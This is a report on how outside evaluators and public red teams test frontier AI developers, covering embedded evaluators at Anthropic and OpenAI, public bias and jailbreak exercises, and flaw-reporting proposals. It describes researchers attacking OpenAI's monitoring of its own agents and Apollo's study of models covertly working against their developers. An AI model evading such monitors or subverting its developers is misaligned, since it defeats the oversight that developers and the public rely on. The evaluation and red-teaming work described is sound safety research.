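The immediate response to the accidents was to stop testing. AISI ended the evaluations related to its incident and temporarily cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular also paused its evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted all outside cyber evaluations of its models.

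A pause in testing is reasonable while evaluators don't know whether their environments are secure. But outsiders learn nothing new about a model's cyber capabilities in the meantime, and with doubling times of under five months, earlier results can become a poor guide within a few weeks. If one evaluator pauses, others can continue, but if a developer withdraws permission, every outside team that needs its consent must stop, including those whose environments were secure.

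## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators need a developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a time, depend on it most. They can read records that no customer sees, but the developer decides whom to let in, which records to open and, to varying degrees, what the evaluators may publish.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow the pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access that month. Both companies have since announced agreements, with very different terms. Most of the work concerns harm that models might do against their developers' wishes, and much less concerns misuse.

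### A three-week pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already tried the arrangement at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI let the researchers see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them whenever they were on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

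The two researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and also given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose the redactions on their own.

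That last condition affects how readers interpret the summary. For example, an evaluator might write that a monitor missed two of five planted attacks, and the company might remove the sentence. If the evaluator can't say that the company removed a finding about the monitor, readers may take the rest of the summary for the whole result and not know what to ask about. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

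### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend.

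METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, which is the design of their neural networks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

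METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

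In exchange, the six work under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR from checking the team's reasoning before publication.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

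Publication rights were difficult to negotiate. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR had publicly proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

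### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's record with Anthropic gives some evidence about whether evaluators lose access after a harsh report. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way that AI research could speed up substantially.

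METR published that verdict on 8 May, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. The company did not shut METR out over an unwelcome review, though this is a single case and Anthropic may have had other reasons to choose METR, such as its reputation.

The next review of that subject was METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of the corresponding chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

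METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk, so outsiders could read the conclusions but not check the reasoning. Publishing the bottleneck analysis might have shown Anthropic's competitors where its research was getting stuck, but it would also have helped the public judge how long the acceleration could last. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this kind of overlap between valuable secrets and evidence about risk leads to disputes and redactions.

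Despite the redactions, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

These reviews were slow for early warning. Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th, and the report covered the period up to 15 July. According to METR's publications list, its review of the misalignment chapter came out on 20 October and its review of the research chapter on 5 November, almost ten and twelve weeks after the report. Before either review appeared, METR published a summary of its evaluation of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Employee-level access could shorten the delay if it lets METR begin work before Anthropic finishes its report.

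### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought all four were good choices but that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September.

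Apollo has the most clearly described task. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

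As in the safety case that Clymer and colleagues propose for misuse, the developer makes specific claims and someone tests each one. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

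METR plans two assessments. One will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will set its own priorities within that run and may find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI chose the run, but did not pick an easy case, since the run is its largest. The other will retest OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, under a preliminary agreement.

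According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand.

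Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but a team that helps fix a model has a stake in the model's success and is poorly placed to judge it for the public.

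### When an employee tells an assessor something

Employees can explain what a company's documents leave out, which tests they found unconvincing and where an outsider should look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

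Apollo can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem without management's knowledge therefore can't safely go to Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

Even when an interview is approved, Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo has independent evidence for it. For example, an engineer might say that OpenAI shortened a safety test to meet a release date. Apollo can report this if the test records show it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

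Requiring confirmation can guard against an employee who is mistaken or knows only part of the story. But an assessor could also address that risk by describing the statement as one person's account and printing the company's reply. Under the attestation rule, OpenAI can keep an accurate statement out of the report whenever no document supports it. Apollo has the right to mention a refusal, but how much that helps depends on how precisely it can describe the question OpenAI would not answer.

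OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It plans to publish two reports that include its methods and limitations, with a list of questions it could not assess.

Von Arx also pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. By her reading, only two of the four could really talk to employees. Anthropic's terms are more generous, because its staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

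The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July–August | METR and Redwood, one person each | Monitoring of OpenAI's own agents | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not disclose redactions themselves |
| Anthropic, first tier | SecureBio | Risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
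| Anthropic, second tier | Unclear | Varies | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can contest redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier | METR, six people | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's | No approval needed; METR can contest redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Six people for four months | Covert action by models against their developers | Selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
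| OpenAI, METR | Unclear | Largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Records and model versions from that run | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Unclear | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Approved models, documents and researchers | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Unclear | Training runs and model internals | "Deep access", not defined further | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

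### Misuse gets the least access

SecureBio is doing the main embedded or related work on misuse. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

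The August chapter is a good test of what a narrow review can do. In it, as The Next Web reported, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. An expert reading the chapter can judge whether Anthropic's argument is sound and whether the company has taken the failure seriously enough. But to find a similar failure that Anthropic has not noticed, the expert would need records of which classifiers ran for which users, and perhaps permission to send test requests through each route.

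Anthropic has a plausible reason to be more careful with a biological review than with one on automated research, because the text could contain details that would help someone make a weapon. But that does not justify letting it block the whole report. Anthropic could put SecureBio in the second tier and add hazardous biological detail to the categories it may redact. SecureBio could then always publish its overall judgement, and readers would know if SecureBio thought Anthropic had removed too much.

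OpenAI's embedded assessments leave out most misuse for now. The company says the first ones focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use, which are separate from customers' behaviour. Contracted testers have examined some misuse risks before, and the outside assessments OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 included hacking and the planning of laboratory work. These tests measured what the model could do, so they provide little evidence of how well OpenAI finds customers who are already misusing it.

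Even METR's six evaluators at Anthropic can't examine that question directly, because they aren't allowed to see customer data. Without it, they can't recheck the accounts that Anthropic investigated and cleared, or look for suspicious accounts that it never flagged.

Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by planting misuse themselves, because the exchanges would be their own and no customer would lose any privacy. An embedded team could then see from internal records when a classifier flagged each account, who reviewed it and why they dismissed it. The tests of internal monitoring at OpenAI were similar in that outsiders tried to get past a monitor and reported where it failed. Similarly, a METR staff member spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Neither company has announced an embedded test of how it monitors customers.

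### Why the companies hold back

The companies' most concrete worry is that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. Anthropic, for example, regards details of its training methods and computing power as trade secrets. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers could learn things from one that would be valuable to the other, even if they don't intend to pass them on. Anthropic's information barrier around the six-person team and OpenAI's rule that devices stay on the premises both address this risk.

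Evaluators can also be hacked. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. But a nonprofit with a few dozen staff will find it hard to match the security of a large AI company, and each additional evaluator with access to unreleased models gives attackers another possible route to those models.

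Both dangers are better reasons to control where evaluators keep information than to limit what they may see. An evaluator can read a confidential document on a company computer and take away only a conclusion. Carly Tryens of AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers, favours a technical version of this, with auditors working in a secure enclave (a protected computing environment). According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), she calls the enclave a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and complains that audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

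Anthropic also argues that its staff know its risks better than outsiders do, and it wants embedded evaluators to narrow that gap. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could decline to renew the arrangement.

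OpenAI defends its narrower terms by saying that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims.

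This is a reasonable way to begin a pilot, especially one with a definite question like Apollo's. But assessors who can speak only to approved employees and cannot see the company's messages do not, in any normal sense, have the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Selecting evidence for its relevance to known claims also makes it harder for assessors to find a problem that OpenAI has not thought of. Mowshowitz also saw the agreements as a retreat from the promise, though he noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make them.

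Mother Jones argued more harshly that an assessment can't be independent if the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. It reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. No arrangement in the table is fully independent, because the developer agreed to the choice of evaluators in each one. But METR's terms at Anthropic give it much more control over method and publication than Transluce appears to have at OpenAI, and simply calling both "not independent" would hide that difference.

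### How much six people can check

Many security specialists welcomed Anthropic's agreement. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but told the magazine that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports, while also having to design its own tests.

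How serious this is depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a company has 10,000 records of its models' behaviour and the evaluators can read 100 of them closely. If 100 of the 10,000 show a fault, a random sample of 100 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only ten do, the chance is about 10 percent, and the evaluators would have to read 1,000 records to raise it to 65 percent. A small team can therefore learn a lot about frequent faults and still miss a rare one, even though the rare one may matter most.

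Evaluators who know what they are looking for don't have to sample at random. They can search for suspicious words, begin with incidents that monitors flagged, or ask an employee which results seemed odd. Interviews and Slack also matter because they help a small team use its time well.

AI can also do some of the reading, but not yet very reliably. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones. They reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

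The new teams are large compared with earlier outside work. Two people worked on the OpenAI pilot for three weeks, a total of six person-weeks. Apollo's six people would put in about 100 person-weeks over four months if they worked full-time, more than twice the 44 person-weeks of attack and research in a minimum-length test of a European bank. But Apollo is studying only one question about a company that keeps training new models, and its agreement ends after four months. Krell's suggestion that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable would apply at least as much to OpenAI.

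### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it avoids the direct form of the bias found among Gujarat's auditors. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Recruiting experts who have no ties to the companies may limit METR's work sooner than funding does. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its website lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leadership, and the six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number. Anthropic keeps the six apart from their colleagues, so METR needs other people for its two assessments at OpenAI.

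AVERI has a similar policy. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AVERI's Miles Brundage, asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, said AVERI had taken no compensation for the work.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire for their assessments. Goodfire has another possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a critical report might make another offer less likely. A cooling-off period, during which the developer could not buy an assessor or hire its staff, would reduce the temptation to soften a report. It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's agreements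 include one.

Faculty, which is also working with Anthropic, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Faculty plans to evaluate models, test them adversarially and check whether they behave as intended, so its work may come to include misuse. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it is unlikely to depend on one client, but the staff who manage the Anthropic contract might still want to keep it.

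Donations can support a few teams like METR's, but they are a less certain way to fund examinations of every large developer year after year, since donors can lose interest and evaluators have to keep persuading them that the work is urgent. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale, much like the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose.

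## Public exercises and researchers who test without a contract

METR's team can read Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic invited it. Most people who test AI models have no such invitation. They use ordinary accounts, choose their own questions and publish without asking permission, but the developer may mistake them for misusers. Organisers of public red-teaming exercises avoid this problem by getting the developers' consent before recruiting members of the public. The participants have no obligations to the developers, but a developer can refuse to take part.

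### Two American exercises

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues describe three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. They argue that in-house red teams are often too uniform, know too much about the system beforehand, and favour the developer's list of harms over the users' own. They also think general lists of harms are hard to apply in a country with different norms.

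The first exercise was part of a pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to NIST's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025).

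Participants tried to make a television guide reveal a plot twist, a meal planner suggest a forbidden ingredient, and a travel adviser state something false, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST (2025) explained in the same report that these tasks stood in for more serious ones. The plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information. This let anyone take part safely, but it limits what the results show, because a developer may protect information about weapons with classifiers that a question about *Friends* would never trigger.

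Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), trained assessors judged the conversations. Even with such simple tasks, they often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken its rules, and they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 assessments. Among the definite answers, 29 percent recorded a violation in NIST's uncalibrated figures and 18 percent in its calibrated ones. These figures also include conversations from fixed prompts and ordinary use, so they aren't the red teamers' success rate.

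NIST published example scores for one application in each task, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Based on the assessors' judgements alone, the travel adviser scored 0.72 on a fixed list of questions and 3.52 with red teamers, and the television guide scored 2.29 and 3.75. The meal planner scored higher on the fixed questions (6.30) than with red teamers (3.74). Its short list of questions about nut allergies and coeliac disease exposed more problems than the red teamers did. The scores also reflect how useful the answers were, so they are only a rough guide, but they support running both kinds of test.

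Humane Intelligence chose the red team for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. The team met in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. The targets were office software built on generative AI, including programs that made videos from text or answered questions about documents. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories from NIST's list of generative AI risks, and judged whether the list was useful for red teaming.

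The exercise found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. But nobody published the results, reportedly for political reasons. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the testers' report was never released, and hinted at the reason by noting the date, January 2025, when the US administration changed.

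Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 methods were, how many were variations on one trick, or whether they would work on other companies' products. The testers were independent of the companies but relied on a government sponsor to release their work. A written agreement on publication, signed before the exercise began, would have given them some protection.

### What local experts noticed in Singapore

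The third exercise has the fullest public record. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to test four language models for cultural bias, and another 308 people took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the models as Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION. Participants saw only code names for the models, so a company's reputation could not influence them.

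The specialists first chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. Most of the final categories were familiar, such as gender, religion and wealth, but Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants added prejudice against young people. Participants then wrote requests that an ordinary user might make. When an answer seemed biased, they flagged it and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the flag.

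In one case, a participant asked the model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes about each group. A tester in California might not have noticed anything wrong.

Examples like this are the best evidence for what public exercises add. But none of the three exercises gave the same task to a developer's own staff, so they can't show how much an in-house team would have missed.

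Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flags from the in-person event. They accepted 49 percent of the English flags and 67 percent of those in regional languages. IMDA took the difference as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but cautioned that the participants' own language skills could have affected the result. Stricter English marking could also explain part of the gap, because IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers, while each country's annotator scored those in its own language.

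The percentages also don't show how often the models gave biased answers, because they leave out answers that nobody flagged. IMDA reported that 86 percent of the accepted cases needed only one prompt, but participants had good reason to give up on longer attempts, because a one-prompt success earned three points and a three-prompt success earned one.

Weak safeguards in a particular language would also help a fraudster who writes in it, though cultural bias itself isn't misuse. IMDA's next challenge, the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), was closer to security testing. Over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warned that protections that look robust in English can fail when users switch to another language or slang.

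### Why uninvited testers risk their accounts

A researcher working alone has no organiser to get the developer's consent to test a commercial model. Red teamers have to try to get around a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. A developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

A ban is the more immediate risk, since a classifier can impose one without any information about the user's purpose. To the developer, a researcher who sends 200 requests for phishing emails looks like a fraudster. Clymer and colleagues propose sparing contracted red teamers from such bans, but a tester without a contract who is banned loses the account, perhaps halfway through a study, and may lose access for other work as well.

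Fear of a ban also affects which subjects people study. A researcher who depends on one company's models may test them for political bias but avoid testing whether they help with cyberattacks, where the classifiers are stricter. The public record would then have the least evidence on the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

For some subjects, the law is an obstacle. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even if a researcher produced them only to show that a model's safeguards fail. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in such cases. American copyright law has limited exemptions for some security research, but they don't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

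### The safe-harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour is necessary because an automatic ban can end a research project even if the company never sues anyone.

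Developers have reason to worry that people misusing AI would claim to be researchers if researchers were protected from bans. The spies of GTG-1002 posed as security firms, and such protection would have helped them continue.

The 2024 proposal therefore suggested that independent institutions, such as universities, could vet the people who received protection, and that researchers who lost their accounts could appeal. Vetting would make it much harder for a criminal to pass as a researcher. But it would also exclude some hobbyists and people without an institution, and testing is opened to the public partly to include them. Anyone could appeal, but only after being banned, and reviewing appeals takes up staff time.

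A developer could also offer a safe harbour without turning off its safeguards. The model could still refuse requests, and staff could still read what the tester's account produced. The developer could limit the protection to one registered account, a stated subject and a few months, and withdraw it if the requests stopped resembling the research plan. Some risk would remain, because a patient person intent on misuse could write a plausible plan.

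Developers have adopted parts of the idea, mostly for conventional security research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have official channels for reporting security flaws. Longpre and colleagues note that these programmes often exclude misuse and harmful content. Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open only to people it invited. It is unclear whether any large developer promises not to sue or ban researchers who test for misuse uninvited. Longpre and colleagues still called such protections "essential" in 2026, two years after the original proposal.

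### How one report reaches several developers

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing channels run by developers, security agencies and public databases as a first step towards FLARE-AI, their system for reporting AI flaws. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American research organisation. Only three of the 12 channels let people report anonymously. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them all.

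Suppose a researcher discovers that three companies' chatbots will write a fraudulent bank letter if the request looks like a translation exercise. FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual material of children?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Here the answer is no. Because a fraudster could use the flaw, the form includes extra questions about malicious use, which it would skip for a flaw like a chatbot giving wrong train times.

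The researcher then describes the flaw and identifies the systems it affects. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, besides a model's name, they need its version, how the researcher reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the user's location, which determines the relevant law. Six fields are compulsory, but a thorough report can fill up to 30. The form links to the policies the flaw may violate and lists suggested recipients for the report.

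Finally, FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The researcher can download it and do nothing more, or select recipients from a list of dozens. Naming the three chatbots automatically adds their developers to the list, along with suitable security agencies and incident databases. One submission can reach all three companies. If the researcher told only one, fraudsters could still use the other two chatbots. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

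Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations committed to connecting their own systems. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option. There is still little evidence on the form's use, and these trials don't show whether people will report more flaws or whether developers will fix them sooner. In conventional software, disclosure by outsiders has led companies to release fixes much faster.

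AI flaws are harder to confirm than most software faults. A jailbreak may work on only one attempt in five, and the developer may have changed the model since the researcher tried it. Reports would be more useful if they gave the number of attempts as well as the successes, because a developer who tried such a jailbreak three times would have about a 51% chance of seeing every attempt fail (0.8³ = 0.51).

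### When outsiders see misuse first

Outsiders can often see harm that happens after a user leaves the chat. A bank's fraud department sees the fraudulent letters its customers receive, and a volunteer who maintains open-source software sees the messages from a colleague who doesn't exist. A tip from outside researchers led Anthropic to the Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

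Such people give warning sooner when more of them bother to report. Suppose a new kind of AI-written fraud reaches 200 people in its first week. If each of them independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report that week is 18 percent. If a simpler form raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one report rises to 87 percent. At that higher rate, a developer that waits for a second report before investigating would still have a 60 percent chance of starting within the week.

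Victims must first suspect that AI was involved, and they can rarely tell which model wrote a letter. FLARE-AI therefore suits them less well than researchers, who know what they were testing. A bank could help by collecting its customers' reports and sending examples to several developers, who could search their records for the text.

A report from a researcher can come earlier still, before anyone has used the flaw. Developers keep that lead time only if they hear of the flaw before the public does. Longpre and colleagues observe that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They also found that almost no reporting forms include a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

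Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 1 percent chance of leaking an unfixed jailbreak, the chance of a leak would be 3 percent with three recipients and 18 percent with 20. For a dangerous flaw, the researcher should therefore send the full method only to companies that can fix it, and give the databases a summary until those companies have done so.

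### Sorting good reports from bad ones

Open channels attract many mistaken or duplicate reports. In Singapore, annotators did not accept about 40 percent of the flags, even though specialists had submitted the in-person ones. A company that receives thousands of reports from untrained users needs someone to read them all and can expect a larger share of errors.

In a public contest in spring 2025, AISI and Gray Swan received 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). No team could examine 62,000 cases individually, and many were probably variations on the same few attacks. But duplicates are useful if the developer counts them before setting them aside, because criminals will probably also find a weakness that 50 strangers find in a week.

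The organisers of an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference tried to improve the quality of participants' submissions. According to Longpre and colleagues, they gave participants a statement of what the model was meant to do and required them to support their claims with statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes. This approach gives developers better evidence, but it takes more work and favours people with technical training.

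Dangerous subjects also call for some selection of participants, because an open invitation to extract instructions for making a virus could give them to someone who wants to use them. The two American exercises suggest a compromise in which anyone can attempt harmless tasks and the organisers invite the best performers to a supervised second round. A second round on biology would also need background checks, because skilled participants may still have bad intentions.

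None of these testers can see live traffic, so they may know that a jailbreak works without knowing whether anyone is using it. Researchers with ordinary accounts also can't test a model before its release, so they can't warn about its flaws until misusers have access too.

### Whose interests public testing serves

Bounties pay some of the people who find flaws in safeguards, but many others are unpaid, especially if the flaw is outside a programme's scope. The prizes in Gray Swan's contest came to $171,800, or $2.77 per successful attack. A company that gets useful results at that price has little reason to hire more red teamers. Relying on volunteers also favours people with spare time or a university salary, who can more easily work without pay.

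In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether such events protect the public or use it as a resource. For the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, they interviewed 26 people and observed three public exercises. Their main criticism is that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built. A participant can show that a chatbot gives harmful advice to tenants, for example, but has no say in whether a housing agency should use a chatbot at all.

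They still see some value in the events as public education, because participants learn how AI models fail and how to use them with care. That benefit does not depend on the developer fixing anything.

Singh and colleagues want organisers to start from the harms people meet in daily life and to involve the public early in a system's development. Singapore partly met these aims by letting participants choose the categories of bias, but the models were already finished. To take part earlier, the public would need access to unreleased systems, which companies have so far given mainly to contracted testers. Participants might then have to accept the confidentiality terms that uncontracted testers avoid.
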